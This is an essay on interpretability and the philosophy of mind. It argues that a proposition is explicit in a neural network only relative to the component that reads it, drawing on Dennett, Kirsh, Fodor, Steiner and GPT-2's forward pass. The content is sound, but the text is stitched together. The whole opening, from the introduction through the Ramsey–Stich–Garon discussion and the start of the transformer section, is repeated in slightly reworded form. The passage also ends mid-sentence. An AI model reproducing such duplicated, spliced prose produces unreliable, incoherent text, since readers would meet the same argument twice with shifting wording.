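# Whether a proposition is explicit in a neural network only relative to the components that read it

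## Explicit content, and how a transformer passes information along

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, using numerical weights adjusted during training. As it runs, it goes through internal states, which researchers usually write as vectors (ordered lists of numbers). Philosophers and researchers in interpretability (the study of how trained networks work) commonly take some of these states to represent things, for example that a certain city is a capital. They also distinguish explicit representation from less direct kinds. Some philosophers hold that what a state represents depends on the parts of the system that use it. If explicitness works the same way, a proposition can be explicit for one part of a network and not for another, and it makes little sense to ask whether it is explicit in the network without naming the part.

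Suppose a researcher runs a language model on several thousand sentences that each mention a city, and records the vector at a middle layer for each sentence. The researcher trains a probe, a small separate model, to predict from the vector alone whether the city is a capital, and the probe is right 95% of the time. The researcher then alters the vectors so that the probe can no longer tell capitals from other cities, and runs the rest of the network on them. The later layers compute almost exactly what they computed before, and the model produces the same text.

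Is the proposition that Paris is a capital explicit in that middle layer? One could say yes, because the information is in a form that a very simple probe can read. One could also say no, because the probe belongs to the researcher and no part of the model does the same job. A third option is to reject the unqualified question and say that the proposition is explicit for the probe but not for the later layers. On this view, a *reader* is any component whose output depends on an internal state it takes as input, and a content is explicit for a reader when that reader can recover it through its own limited operation, without further processing by other parts.

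When we talk about recovering a content from a state, we assume that the two differ. Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005) distinguishes the vehicle, which is the particular material thing that represents; the content, which is what the vehicle carries; and the medium, which is the stuff that realises the vehicle, such as ink, sand, sound waves or silicon. An English sentence and its French translation are different vehicles with the same content. In the example, the vehicle is a pattern of several hundred numbers, which is neither true nor false, and the content is the true proposition that Paris is a capital. Steiner also warns that the content an interpreter assigns to a vehicle may be far from the content its physical properties really carry, and this warning applies directly to the researcher with the probe.

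A proposition is a content that can be true or false, and representing one involves several parts. Dienes and Perner (1998), in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, divide the knowledge that the animal in front of me is a cat into these parts: an individual (this animal), a property (being a cat), the predication of the property to the individual, and the further points that this is so now and in fact rather than in a story. Some of these can stay implicit while others are explicit. They borrow an example from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, in which a person calls out "cat" or "dog" as someone holds up an animal. The word makes only the property explicit, and the listener gathers from the situation that this particular object is the cat. The probe example is much the same. A vector that shifts in a certain direction whenever the text mentions a capital may make explicit only the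 property of being a capital, while the link to Paris depends on where in the text the vector occurs.

### Explicit, implicit and tacit

Dienes and Perner count a fact as explicitly represented when a system has an internal state whose function is to indicate that fact. They add in a note that the system must be capable of at least two states, one for the fact and another for its negation or for staying noncommittal. Their definition does not consider what uses the state, except insofar as that use might determine the state's function.

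"Styles of Mental Representation" (1983), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, relies more openly on use and divides representation into explicit, implicit and tacit. According to Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, an explicit representation is a physical object that has a meaning under some scheme of interpretation, and that the system physically stores and can interpret and use. The last condition would exclude a slip of paper with "2 + 2 = 4" on it, sealed inside the case of a pocket calculator. Any schoolchild could read the slip, but the calculator cannot, so it is not one of the calculator's explicit representations. Spitzer's own example, by contrast, is a calculator that works from a look-up table. The table's entries are explicit because the calculator consults them to produce its answers.

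This account leaves unclear what does the interpreting and using, and what "can" means. It attributes the interpreting and using to "the system", which is harmless for a pocket calculator but much less so for a network with hundreds of components that each take in the same vector and do different things with it. (Philosophers also disagree over whether explicitness depends on a state's physical form or on how easily the system can get at its content.) *Cognitive Science and Phenomenal Consciousness* (O'Brien and Opie, 1997) discusses the same difficulty with "can" in theories of consciousness. Some of these theories pick out the vehicles that are poised to influence reasoning and action, while others pick out the vehicles that are actually doing so. O'Brien and Opie argue that the first group cannot be marked off, since at any moment almost any vehicle might become influential, depending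 on what the system has to deal with next. Their conclusion may be too strong for a trained network with fixed weights, where one can often work out which inputs would make a component respond. But what a component could read still differs from what it does read, and the example of the probe depends on that difference.

In Dennett's sense, a system *implicitly* represents whatever follows logically from what it represents explicitly. If it explicitly represents that Eeyore is a donkey and that all donkeys have ears, it implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if the question has never come up. Dienes and Perner use the word more broadly, for any supporting fact that must hold for the explicit part to mean what it does. For example, someone who calls a man a bachelor implicitly conveys that he is unmarried. From here on, "implicit" has Dennett's narrower sense.

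*Tacit* representation is the least clear-cut of the three. A pocket calculator gives 4 for 2 + 2 without consulting any stored rule or table, because its engineers built the circuits to conform to arithmetic. Spitzer defines a tacit representation as whatever structure disposes a system to behave in a certain way, without the system using that structure as a representation of anything. This may not deserve to be called representation at all. Spitzer argues that it does, because the circuitry carries information about how to do arithmetic and has the function of carrying it, which are the philosopher Fred Dretske's two conditions for representation. A sceptic could easily reject the first half of this defence, since it relies on an admittedly everyday notion of information. The distinction holds either way, because a look-up table and an adding circuit work differently even when they give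 identical answers.

Any system with explicit representations must also have tacit ones. Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, illustrates this with a chess player. If we explain how someone finds a legal move by supposing that they have a picture of the board in their head, we still have to explain how they find a legal move on that inner board. If we add an inner statement of the rule for knights, something must still apply it. At some point a mechanism has to just do the right thing without consulting anything further. Steiner notes that for Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, the best-known defenders of explicit symbols, rule-following must also end in hardwired processes. A reader's ability to read is therefore tacit, and in a neural network it lies in the reader's weights.

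Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, was arguing against a popular picture of language models in which a model represents each thing it knows by a dedicated direction in the space of its internal vectors. On this view, if a model can state a fact for which researchers have found no direction, they should keep looking. Smith grants that many such directions exist. But the model's ability to state a fact shows that there is a direction to find only if all representation is explicit, and a model might instead produce the fact from a collection of mechanisms, none of which contains a state for it. Smith also suggests that the mechanisms may come first and that the directions are sometimes a by-product of what they do. The probe in the opening example could have found such a by-product, which can be read from the model's vectors but which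 no later computation depends on.

### The argument that networks contain no beliefs

Philosophers were debating whether neural networks have separate states for separate propositions well before language models existed. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, gave what Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, calls the most widely debated argument from neural networks to the conclusion that there are no beliefs. They say common sense takes beliefs to be functionally discrete, to have meanings, and to cause other beliefs and behaviour, which they call propositional modularity. Inspector Clouseau may believe both that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service, and either belief would let him infer that the butler is lying; common sense assumes that there is a fact about which one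 he used. Ramsey and colleagues trained Network A, which had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, on sixteen coded propositions such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", until it gave an output above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. Every weight helps to encode many propositions, and every answer draws on many weights, so they argue that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition played a part in a given answer. Network B, trained on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs", differed from Network A in many scattered ways, with no identifiable part that held the addition. They conclude that if human memory works like this, nothing in us fits the common-sense description of a belief, and beliefs no more exist than phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things.

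The argument is conditional, and Ramsey and colleagues did not claim that human memory works like this. In Dennett's terms, the network they describe has tacit knowledge that dogs have fur. The network is not a look-up table, because it also gave the right answer for "Cats have legs", which was not among its training examples. The most relevant reply to them here is based on activity instead of weights. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and one could call that pattern the network's representation of the proposition. Ramsey and colleagues answer that a belief lasts for years while nobody is using it, whereas the pattern exists only while the network is processing that input. They also reject identifying the belief with the lasting disposition to produce the pattern, because the dispositions for different propositions are not separable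 in the way that Clouseau's two beliefs are.

This seems right about long-standing beliefs. But it doesn't address whether a passing pattern of activity makes a proposition explicit while it lasts, which is the question about the probe. They also concede that their argument would be "seriously undermined" if someone discovered a hidden, functionally discrete encoding in such networks, though they put the burden on the critic to show that one is likely. Interpretability researchers now routinely look for such encodings. If explicitness depends on which component reads the encoding, though, researchers who find one will also need to say which component it is discrete for.

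### One forward pass of a transformer

The networks at issue today are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes a stretch of text and scores every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). This computation is called a forward pass. The weights stay fixed throughout, and only the activity changes. For example, the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers. Its arrangement is typical, though newer models vary the details.

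At the start of the pass, the model looks up each token of the text in a table that holds one vector of 768 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. It then adds a second vector that depends on the token's position. From then on, each position $i$ has a running vector $x_i$, called the *residual stream*.

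## Explicit content, and how a transformer passes information along

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, using numerical weights adjusted during training. As it runs, it produces patterns of activity called internal states, which researchers usually write as vectors (ordered lists of numbers). Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, and philosophers commonly take some of these states to represent things, for example that a certain city is a capital. They also distinguish representing something explicitly from representing it less directly. Some philosophers hold that what a state represents depends on the parts of the system that use it. If explicitness works the same way, a proposition can be explicit for one part of a network and not for another, and it makes little sense to ask whether it is explicit in the network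 without naming the part.

Suppose a researcher runs a language model on several thousand sentences that each mention a city, and records the vector at a middle layer for each sentence. The researcher then trains a probe, a small separate model, to predict from the vector alone whether the city is a capital, and the probe is right 95% of the time. Next, the researcher alters the vectors so that the probe can no longer tell capitals from other cities, and runs the rest of the network on them. The later layers compute almost exactly what they did before, and the model produces the same text.

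One can call the proposition that Paris is a capital explicit in that middle layer, because the information is there in a form that a very simple probe can pick up. One can also say that it is not explicit, because the probe belongs to the researcher and no part of the model does the same job. A third option is to reject the unqualified question and say that the proposition is explicit for the probe but not for the later layers. On this view, a *reader* is any component that takes an internal state as input and produces output that depends on it. A content is explicit for a reader when the reader can recover it through its own limited operation, without further processing by other parts.

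When we talk of recovering a content from a state, we already assume that the two differ. In *Mental Explicitness*, Steiner (2005) distinguishes the vehicle, which is the particular material thing that does the representing, from the content it carries and the medium that realises it, such as ink, sand, sound waves or silicon. An English sentence and its French translation are different vehicles with the same content. In the example, the vehicle is a pattern of several hundred numbers and the content is that Paris is a capital. Only the content, which is true, has a truth value. Steiner also warns that the content an interpreter assigns to a vehicle may be far from the content its physical properties really carry, which applies directly to the researcher with the probe.

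A proposition is a content that can be true or false, and representing one involves several parts. Dienes and Perner (1998), in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, divide a person's knowledge that the animal in front of them is a cat into an individual (this animal), a property (being a cat), the predication of the property to the individual, and the further points that this is so now, and in fact rather than in a story. Some of these can be explicit while others stay implicit. In an example they borrow from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, a person calls out "cat" or "dog" when shown an animal. The word makes only the property explicit, and the listener gets from the situation that this particular object is the cat. The probe example is similar. A vector that shifts in a certain direction whenever the text mentions a capital may make explicit only the property of being a capital,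 while the link to Paris depends on where in the text the vector occurs.

### Explicit, implicit and tacit

Dienes and Perner count a fact as explicitly represented when an internal state has the function of indicating that fact. They add in a note that the system must be capable of at least two states, one for the fact and another for its negation or for staying noncommittal. Their definition does not include what uses the state, except insofar as use might determine the state's function.

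The philosopher Daniel Dennett brings in use more openly. His paper "Styles of Mental Representation" (1983) divides representation into explicit, implicit and tacit. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) describes an explicit representation, in Dennett's division, as a physical object that has a meaning under some system of interpretation and is physically stored in a system that can interpret and use it. If a slip of paper reading "2 + 2 = 4" were sealed inside a pocket calculator, a person who opened the case could read it but the calculator could not, so on this account the slip would not be one of the calculator's explicit representations. Spitzer's own example is a calculator that works from a look-up table, whose entries are explicit because the calculator consults them to produce its answers.

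This account leaves two things open. First, it attributes the interpreting and using to "the system", which works for a pocket calculator but much less well for a network in which dozens of components take in the same vector and do different things with it. (Philosophers also disagree over whether explicitness depends on a state's physical form or on how easily the system can get at its content.) Second, the word "can" is imprecise. O'Brien and Opie (1997), in *Cognitive Science and Phenomenal Consciousness*, describe the same difficulty in theories of consciousness. Some of these theories pick out the vehicles that are poised to influence reasoning and action, while others pick out the vehicles that are actually doing so. O'Brien and Opie argue that the poised vehicles can't be identified, because at any moment almost any vehicle might become influential, depending on what the system has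 to deal with next. Their conclusion may be too strong for a trained network with fixed weights, where one can often work out which inputs would make a component respond. But what a component could read still differs from what it does read, and the example of the probe depends on that difference.

In Dennett's sense, a system *implicitly* represents whatever follows logically from what it explicitly represents. A system that explicitly represents that Eeyore is a donkey and that all donkeys have ears implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if the question has never come up. Dienes and Perner use the word more widely, for any supporting fact that must hold for the explicit part to mean what it does. For example, someone who calls a man a bachelor implicitly conveys that he is unmarried. From here on, "implicit" has Dennett's narrower sense.

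*Tacit* representation is harder to define. A pocket calculator gives 4 for 2 + 2 without looking up any rule or table, because its engineers built the circuits to conform to arithmetic. Spitzer defines a tacit representation as any structure that disposes a system to behave in a certain way but that the system does not use as a representation of anything. One may doubt that this is representation at all. Spitzer replies that the circuitry carries information about how to do arithmetic and has the function of carrying it, which are Fred Dretske's two conditions for representation. The claim that it carries information relies on an admittedly everyday notion of information, and a sceptic could easily reject it. The distinction holds either way, because a look-up table and an adding circuit work differently even when they give the same answers.

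Any system with explicit representations must also have tacit ones. Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, illustrates this with a chess player. We might explain how the player finds a legal move by supposing that they have a picture of the board in their head, but then we have to explain how they find a legal move on the inner board. If we add an inner statement of the rule for knights, something must apply that statement. At some point a mechanism has to produce the right behavior without reading a further representation. Steiner notes that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, two of the best-known defenders of explicit symbols, also hold that rule-following must end in hardwired processes. A reader's ability to read is therefore itself tacit, and in a neural network it lies in the reader's weights.

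Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, aimed the argument at the popular view that a language model represents each fact it can produce by a dedicated direction in the space of its internal vectors. On this view, if researchers have found no direction for such a fact, they should keep looking. Smith grants that many such directions exist. But the conclusion that researchers should keep looking follows only if all representation is explicit, and a model might produce the fact from a collection of mechanisms, none of which contains a state for it. Smith also suggests that the mechanisms may come first and that the directions are sometimes a by-product of them. The probe in the opening example could have found such a by-product, which researchers can read but nothing later in the model depends on.

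### The argument that networks contain no beliefs

Philosophers were debating whether neural networks have separate states for separate propositions well before language models. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon 1990) argues from neural networks to the conclusion that there are no beliefs. Frances Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, calls this the most widely debated argument of its kind. Ramsey and colleagues say that common sense takes beliefs to be functionally discrete, to have meanings, and to cause other beliefs and behaviour. They call this propositional modularity. For example, Inspector Clouseau may believe both that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief would help him infer that the butler is lying, and common sense assumes that there is a fact about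 which one he used. Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network A, which had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, on sixteen coded propositions such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", until it gave an output above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. Every weight helps to encode many propositions, and every answer draws on many weights, so they argue that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular proposition helped produce a given answer. Network B, trained on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs", differed from Network A in many scattered ways, and no identifiable part of it held the added proposition. If human memory works like this, they conclude, nothing in the head fits the common-sense description of a belief. Beliefs would then be like phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped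 from burning things but that does not exist.

The argument is conditional, and Ramsey and colleagues did not claim that human memory works this way. In Dennett's terms, they describe a network whose knowledge that dogs have fur is tacit. The network did more than look up stored answers, since it answered correctly for "Cats have legs", which was not among its training examples. The most relevant objection here concerns the network's activity instead of its weights. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and one could call that pattern the network's representation of the proposition. Ramsey and colleagues answer that a belief lasts for years while nobody is using it, whereas the pattern exists only while the network is processing that input. They also reject identifying the belief with the lasting disposition to produce the pattern,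 because such dispositions are not separable from one another in the way that Clouseau's two beliefs are.

This seems right about long-standing beliefs, but it doesn't address whether a passing pattern of activity makes a proposition explicit while it lasts, which is the question about the probe. They also concede that their argument would be "seriously undermined" if someone discovered a hidden, functionally discrete encoding in such networks, though they put the burden on the critic to show that one is likely. Interpretability researchers now routinely look for such encodings. If explicitness varies with the component that reads the encoding, though, researchers who find one will also have to say which component it is discrete for.

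### One forward pass of a transformer

The networks at issue today are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes a stretch of text and gives a score to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The computation from text to scores is called a forward pass. During the pass, the weights stay fixed and only the activity changes. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers in a typical arrangement, though newer models vary the details.

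The pass begins with a table that holds one vector of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the vector for each token in the text and adds a second vector that depends on the token's position. From then on each position $i$ has a running vector $x_i$, the *residual stream*. Each layer updates it twice, both times by addition:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_h \text{head}_h(i), \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \text{FF}(x_i)$$

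The layer's attention heads produce the first update, and its feed-forward layer produces the second. Because updates are added, no component overwrites an earlier one's contribution, though it can add something that cancels it. A component halfway up receives a single vector in which the contributions of the token table and every earlier layer are added together.

Every component reads a *normalised* version of this vector, $\hat{x}_i$. To compute it, the model subtracts the average of the 768 numbers, divides by their spread, and applies a learned rescaling. A change to any part of the vector therefore slightly rescales the rest, which makes it hard to alter one thing in the stream without affecting others.

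An *attention head* moves information between positions. It multiplies the normalised vectors by three matrices of its own to get a query, a key and a value for each position, each only 64 numbers long. Then it compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$:

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q\hat{x}_i)\cdot(W_K\hat{x}_j)}{\sqrt{64}}\right), \qquad \text{head}(i) = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\hat{x}_j$$

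The softmax turns the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head uses these weights to average the values, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, turns the resulting 64 numbers into 768, which the head adds to the stream. So the stream affects both which positions the head takes information from, through the queries and keys, and what information it takes, through the values. Each of GPT-2's 12 layers has 12 heads, each with its own matrices.

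The *feed-forward layer* has 3,072 neurons and works on each position separately. Neuron $k$ computes a weighted sum of the normalised vector plus a constant, $u_k \cdot \hat{x}_i + b_k$, and applies a function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The neuron's output scales a fixed vector of 768 numbers, and the layer adds all these scaled vectors to the stream.

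After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more, and the *output head* (unrelated to attention heads) multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Only the vector at the last position is used to predict the next token. Information in the stream at an earlier position can affect that prediction only if an attention head in a later layer carries it forward.

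A *probe* stands outside all this. In its simplest form it is a linear classifier, which computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is the recorded vector, $w$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher labels the examples (capital or not), fits $w$ and $b$ to some of them, and measures accuracy on the others. It matters which others. The stream still contains the token vector for "Paris", so a probe that meets the same cities in training and in testing can do well by learning a list of capitals, and the test should use cities that are new to it. Some researchers use probes with hidden layers of their own, which can recover more and for that reason say less about the form in which the model holds the information.

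A linear probe has almost the same form as a single feed-forward neuron. Both take a weighted sum, add a constant and apply a fixed curve. Normalisation aside, a neuron in the next layer with the weights $w$ and $b$ would distinguish capitals from other cities just as the probe does. But the model may have no such neuron, and no attention head whose matrices preserve the direction $w$. Fitting the probe doesn't involve the weights that determine this, so the probe would score 95 in 100 either way.

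## Explicitness as physical form and explicitness as ease of access

A successful linear probe shows something about the form of the vectors and about what a weighted sum can extract from them. Philosophers disagree about which of the two matters for explicitness. Some say a content is explicit when a state has the right physical form, whatever anything does with it. Others say it is explicit when something can access it quickly and use it. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh called these the structural view and the process view in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990).

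The difference is easier to see with written numbers than with vectors. Suppose a device receives a numeral and has to signal whether the number is even. The numeral may be in binary, in Roman numerals, or in the form of a product of primes:

| Notation | Thirty-eight | Thirty-nine | The number is even if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 100110 | 100111 | the last digit is 0 |
| Roman | XXXVIII | XXXIX | the I's and V's together come to an even count |
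| Product of primes | 2 × 19 | 3 × 13 | one of the factors is 2 |

The Roman rule works because I and V are the only Roman symbols with odd values, and subtracting an odd value has the same effect on evenness as adding it. Each notation fixes the number completely, so all three numerals for thirty-eight carry the information that it is even. The numerals illustrate a distinction that Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon drew in 1987. They held that two representations can be informationally equivalent and still differ computationally, since the same data can suit one kind of processing better than another (Waszek, 2024, *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?*). Whether the evenness of thirty-eight is explicit in all three numerals or only in some depends on the definition of *explicit*.

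### Representation by intrinsic form

In a passage that Steiner quotes, Fodor describes explicit representation as "representation by intrinsic properties of a situation". In the standard case, these are properties of a symbol. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its relations to anything else. For example, the marks in the numeral XXXVIII and their order are intrinsic to it, but its location over a shop door is not. Fodor calls the relevant properties syntactic, meaning something close to shape, though he allows that syntax may be a more abstract physical property.

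Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, reaches a similar definition by asking how much of a theory's notation corresponds to anything in the system it describes. A set of rules may predict the system's behaviour as a whole even though no rule corresponds to anything inside it. Alternatively, each rule may correspond to some internal object, in which case it matters whether the system has thirty rules or forty. Pylyshyn reserves "explicit" for a closer match, where the terms of each rule, and the structure that connects them, correspond to distinct properties of the system. Planets conform to the equations of motion, but nothing in a planet corresponds to the terms of an equation. The early stages of human vision work as though they assumed that light usually comes from above and that the distance to a surface changes gradually. Pylyshyn notes that nobody thinks they use an explicit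 representation of these assumptions, whereas Sherlock Holmes does use explicit beliefs when he weighs a clue.

Fodor and Pylyshyn insisted on form because of a problem about causation. Clouseau's belief that the hotel is closed seems to lead him to a conclusion because of what the belief is about. But a physical mechanism can respond only to the physical properties of its input, and being about a hotel does not seem to be one of those. Digital computers suggest a solution. A computer manipulates symbols by their form alone, but if the forms vary with the contents in the right way, the results also make sense in terms of the contents. Fodor's *formality condition* is that mental states have their effects in virtue of their form. A thought that has effects because of its content must therefore have a form that encodes that content. Fodor's motto for this was "No intentional causation without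 explicit representation". It applies only to thoughts that are active and playing a causal role at the time, not to the rules that operate on them.

Their second reason concerned structure. Someone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that such abilities come together because thoughts, like sentences, consist of reusable parts in a definite arrangement. They say that connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, hope to get intelligent behaviour without such structured expressions, but they accept that one could build a symbol-processing system out of a network. The structural view therefore allows a network to represent something explicitly, but only if the network's activity includes symbols with the right form.

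Steiner doubts that the brain meets this requirement. Neuroscientists have given up the idea that a neuron, or a fixed group of neurons, is devoted to a single content, and the same cells take part in many representations. A defender of Fodor can answer that these facts concern only how the brain realises its symbols, and that psychology may ignore them. Steiner replies that anyone who defines explicitness as a kind of physical presence can't treat the physical facts about storage as irrelevant to it, which seems fair to me.

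The number example raises a different difficulty. A binary numeral has a distinct part, its last digit, that is 0 exactly when the number is even. A product of primes likewise includes the factor 2 exactly when the number is even. The Roman numeral has no distinct part that indicates evenness, so one would expect the structural view to count evenness as explicit in the first two notations and not in the third. But containing an even number of I's and V's combined is also an intrinsic property of the marks XXXVIII. Taken literally, Fodor's definition implies that the Roman numeral encodes evenness by its form too. Excluding it requires adding that the property must be of a kind that some mechanism responds to, and then the definition is no longer about the symbol alone.

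Stephen Stich, whom Steiner also quotes, accepts this consequence for mental states in general. On Stich's account, a brain state has its syntactic properties because of how it interacts causally with other states, so they are not intrinsic to it. Fodor could accept much of this and still hold that a symbol's form is the same for every process in the system. That is plausible for a conventional computer, where one processor with one set of instructions handles all the symbols, but much less plausible for a transformer, where every attention head and every neuron has its own weights and so responds to different properties of the same vector.

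### Kirsh and reading in constant time

Kirsh starts from the idea that computation makes implicit information explicit. When someone works out that the cube root of 125 is 5, they go from a description that is not explicitly about 5 to one that is. Both expressions are well formed and refer to the same number, so the difference is how much work it takes to tell which number that is.

According to Steiner's summary, Kirsh then asks why we naturally think of explicit information as something like a written word. Written words have four properties that encourage this. A word has a definite location, where we can see it. It is movable, in that its meaning stays the same across contexts (except for words like "here" and "I"). It has a definite meaning, and that meaning is available, because people who know the language grasp it directly, without translating or interpreting.

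On paper these properties occur together, so it hardly matters which of them we have in mind. Elsewhere they come apart. The expression "cube root of 125" has a location, can be moved and has a definite meaning, but the number 5 is not available to someone who can't do the calculation. The weights of a trained network are the opposite case. No fact has a place of its own in them, and yet the network can produce any of the facts straight away. Anyone who judges explicitness by location will call the facts in the weights implicit, and anyone who judges by availability will call them explicit. Kirsh concludes that our intuitions about the two terms are inconsistent, and proposes four conditions in place of the properties of words:

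1. The symbols are easy to separate from one another.
2. It is trivial to identify each symbol and what it means.
3. An operator can read each symbol in constant time, and the symbol fits within the operator's span of attention.
4. The information that a symbol explicitly encodes depends on the set of processes that it activates in constant time.

A process takes constant time if the number of steps stays below some fixed limit however large the input becomes. Reading the first name on a list takes constant time, while searching an unsorted list for a particular name does not. Pylyshyn treats a person's response time as evidence about internal steps, but he thinks the structure it reveals exists independently of that time. For Kirsh, explicitness "really concerns" speed of access, though Steiner thinks Kirsh also requires a distinct physical symbol.

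These conditions sort the numerals differently. A device that reads a binary numeral from the right needs only one digit, however long the numeral is. A device that reads it from the left has to wait for the last digit, so its time grows with the length. Evenness is therefore explicit in 100110 for the first device but not for the second, although the marks are identical. In Roman numerals, all the I's and V's fall within the last four symbols, so a device that starts from the right can count them in constant time. Evenness is explicit there too, although Roman notation looked worst on the structural view. In a product of primes, one check is enough if the smallest factor comes first. If the factors can come in any order, the device may have to check all of them, and there is no limit to how many there are.

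Hadley (1995), in *The "explicit-implicit" distinction*, objects that requiring explicit information to be readable in constant time is far too strict, because it excludes virtually all sentences of natural language. It probably excludes them because longer sentences take longer to parse. This would count against the requirement, since printed sentences are among the clearest examples of explicit information. Hadley also denies that Kirsh has shown our ordinary use of "explicit" and "implicit" to be seriously confused or inconsistent, and offers definitions meant to preserve our firm judgements about straightforward cases.

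Specifying the reader and the content answers part of Hadley's objection. Most people can identify every word of "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" at a glance but need time to work out which animal died. It is natural to say that the words are explicit for them but the proposition is not. Nobody would say this about "The rat died", so a limit that treats the two sentences alike is in the wrong place. The condition can also be too lenient, since a network of fixed depth does everything in a fixed number of steps. A better limit would depend on what the particular reader can do in a single operation.

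One could also give up the sharp limit. In *Explicitness With Psychological Ground*, Martínez and Ezquerro (1998) take a position between the two views. They propose three conditions that keep a structural requirement but make explicitness a matter of degree. They defend the conditions with psychological research, including Annette Karmiloff-Smith's work on how children's knowledge develops, and use them to ask whether connectionist systems contain explicit rules. Degrees would help with Hadley's sentences, because a long sentence could be less explicit than a short one without being implicit. They would also allow for the fact that counting up to four Roman symbols takes more work than checking one binary digit, a difference that constant time ignores. Still, any such scale depends on the reader. For the device that receives its digits from the left, a very long binary numeral may take more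 work than a Roman one.

### Ease of use and variety of use

Clark (1992), in *The Presence of a Symbol*, builds on Kirsh's work and concludes that code and process are inextricable. Clark writes that classicists of the time "worship in the presence" of inner symbols, while connectionists "revel in the absence". Clark argues that both sides assumed they knew what it would be for a symbol to be present, and gave too little attention to the processing that helps determine it. In a passage that Steiner quotes, Clark replaces the single scale from implicit to explicit with a two-dimensional space, defined by how easily the system can use the information and in how many ways.

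The numerals show why one might want both dimensions. Writing a number as a product of primes makes it easy to tell whether the number is even, is divisible by 3, or shares a factor with another number. But comparing sizes is hard, since there is no obvious way to see that 3 × 13 exceeds 2 × 19 without multiplying out. Binary numerals are good for evenness, size and addition, and less good for most questions about divisibility. The second dimension, variety of use, is irrelevant if the device only has to detect evenness, but it matters for a system that does many things with the same number.

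Hugh Clapin's view, from a short 1999 commentary, is closer to the idea that explicitness depends on a reader. Steiner quotes him as saying that whether information is explicit depends on its availability "to various processes in the system". This could mean that a content is explicit when many processes can use it, which is roughly Clark's second dimension. It could also mean that a content is explicit for the processes it is available to and inexplicit for the others. On the second interpretation, 2 × 19 makes evenness explicit for the device that detects it but leaves size inexplicit for a device that compares numbers. Clark's variety of use is then the number of readers for which a content is explicit, and the definition of explicitness no longer has to include it.

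Steiner reads Clark and Clapin as dropping the requirement that explicit knowledge have a distinct physical symbol. On this process view, as Steiner describes it, knowledge is explicit if a network can easily unfold it from its weights, even though it has no separate vehicle. Ramsey and colleagues' Network A knows that dogs have fur, and this knowledge counted as tacit in Dennett's terms, but on the process view it counts as explicit in the weights, even while the network is idle.

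### Steiner's objections, applied to a single component

Steiner finds this result unacceptable and makes three objections to the process view. All three concern what the whole system can do with a content, so we need to check whether they also apply to a definition that refers to one component.

One objection to the process view is that it excludes sealed-off modules. The visual system may contain states that have a distinct format and obvious effects but that nothing outside the visual system can use. If a content is explicit only when the system as a whole can use it easily and in various ways, these states represent nothing explicitly, which seems wrong. The objection does not apply to a definition that makes explicitness relative to components, because an early visual state can be explicit for the next stage of visual processing and for nothing else. Steiner more or less allows for this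 in the paper's conclusion, granting that a content may need a user but that the user need not be the whole system.

Another objection is that the process view blurs the difference between stored and active states. As Steiner notes, a state can be accessible at a given time without being accessed at that time. Treating explicitness as relative to a component partly answers this objection. A network's components take patterns of activity as input, not one another's weights. So the knowledge that dogs have fur is not explicit for any part of Network A while it is stored in the weights. At most, it becomes explicit for the output unit when the four hidden units take on their values.

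A component may be able to recover a content from an active state without using it. For example, an attention head's value matrix may be able to extract whether a city is a capital, but on a particular text the head may give that city's position a weight close to zero, so that almost nothing about the city reaches its output. If "explicit" means recoverable, the content is explicit for the head, and whether the head used it is a separate question.

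Steiner's most basic objection is that the process view confuses accessibility with presence. Explicitness should depend on what is in the vehicle, but the process view defines it by the abilities of whatever uses the vehicle. Defining explicitness relative to a single component doesn't avoid this objection. If an engineer rebuilds the device so that it can count I's and V's, evenness becomes explicit in XXXVIII without any change to the marks. Anyone who holds that explicitness is relative to a reader must likewise accept that editing a later layer of a network could make a content explicit in a vector, or stop it from being explicit, without changing the vector.

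It is less damaging than it sounds, because the form of the vehicle still matters. Suppose the device is a single artificial neuron, which fires when a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant is above zero. For binary numerals, let the inputs be the digits, with $d_0$ the last. For products of primes, let them be the number of times each prime occurs, with $n_2$ the count for the prime 2. Then the neuron detects evenness if it fires when

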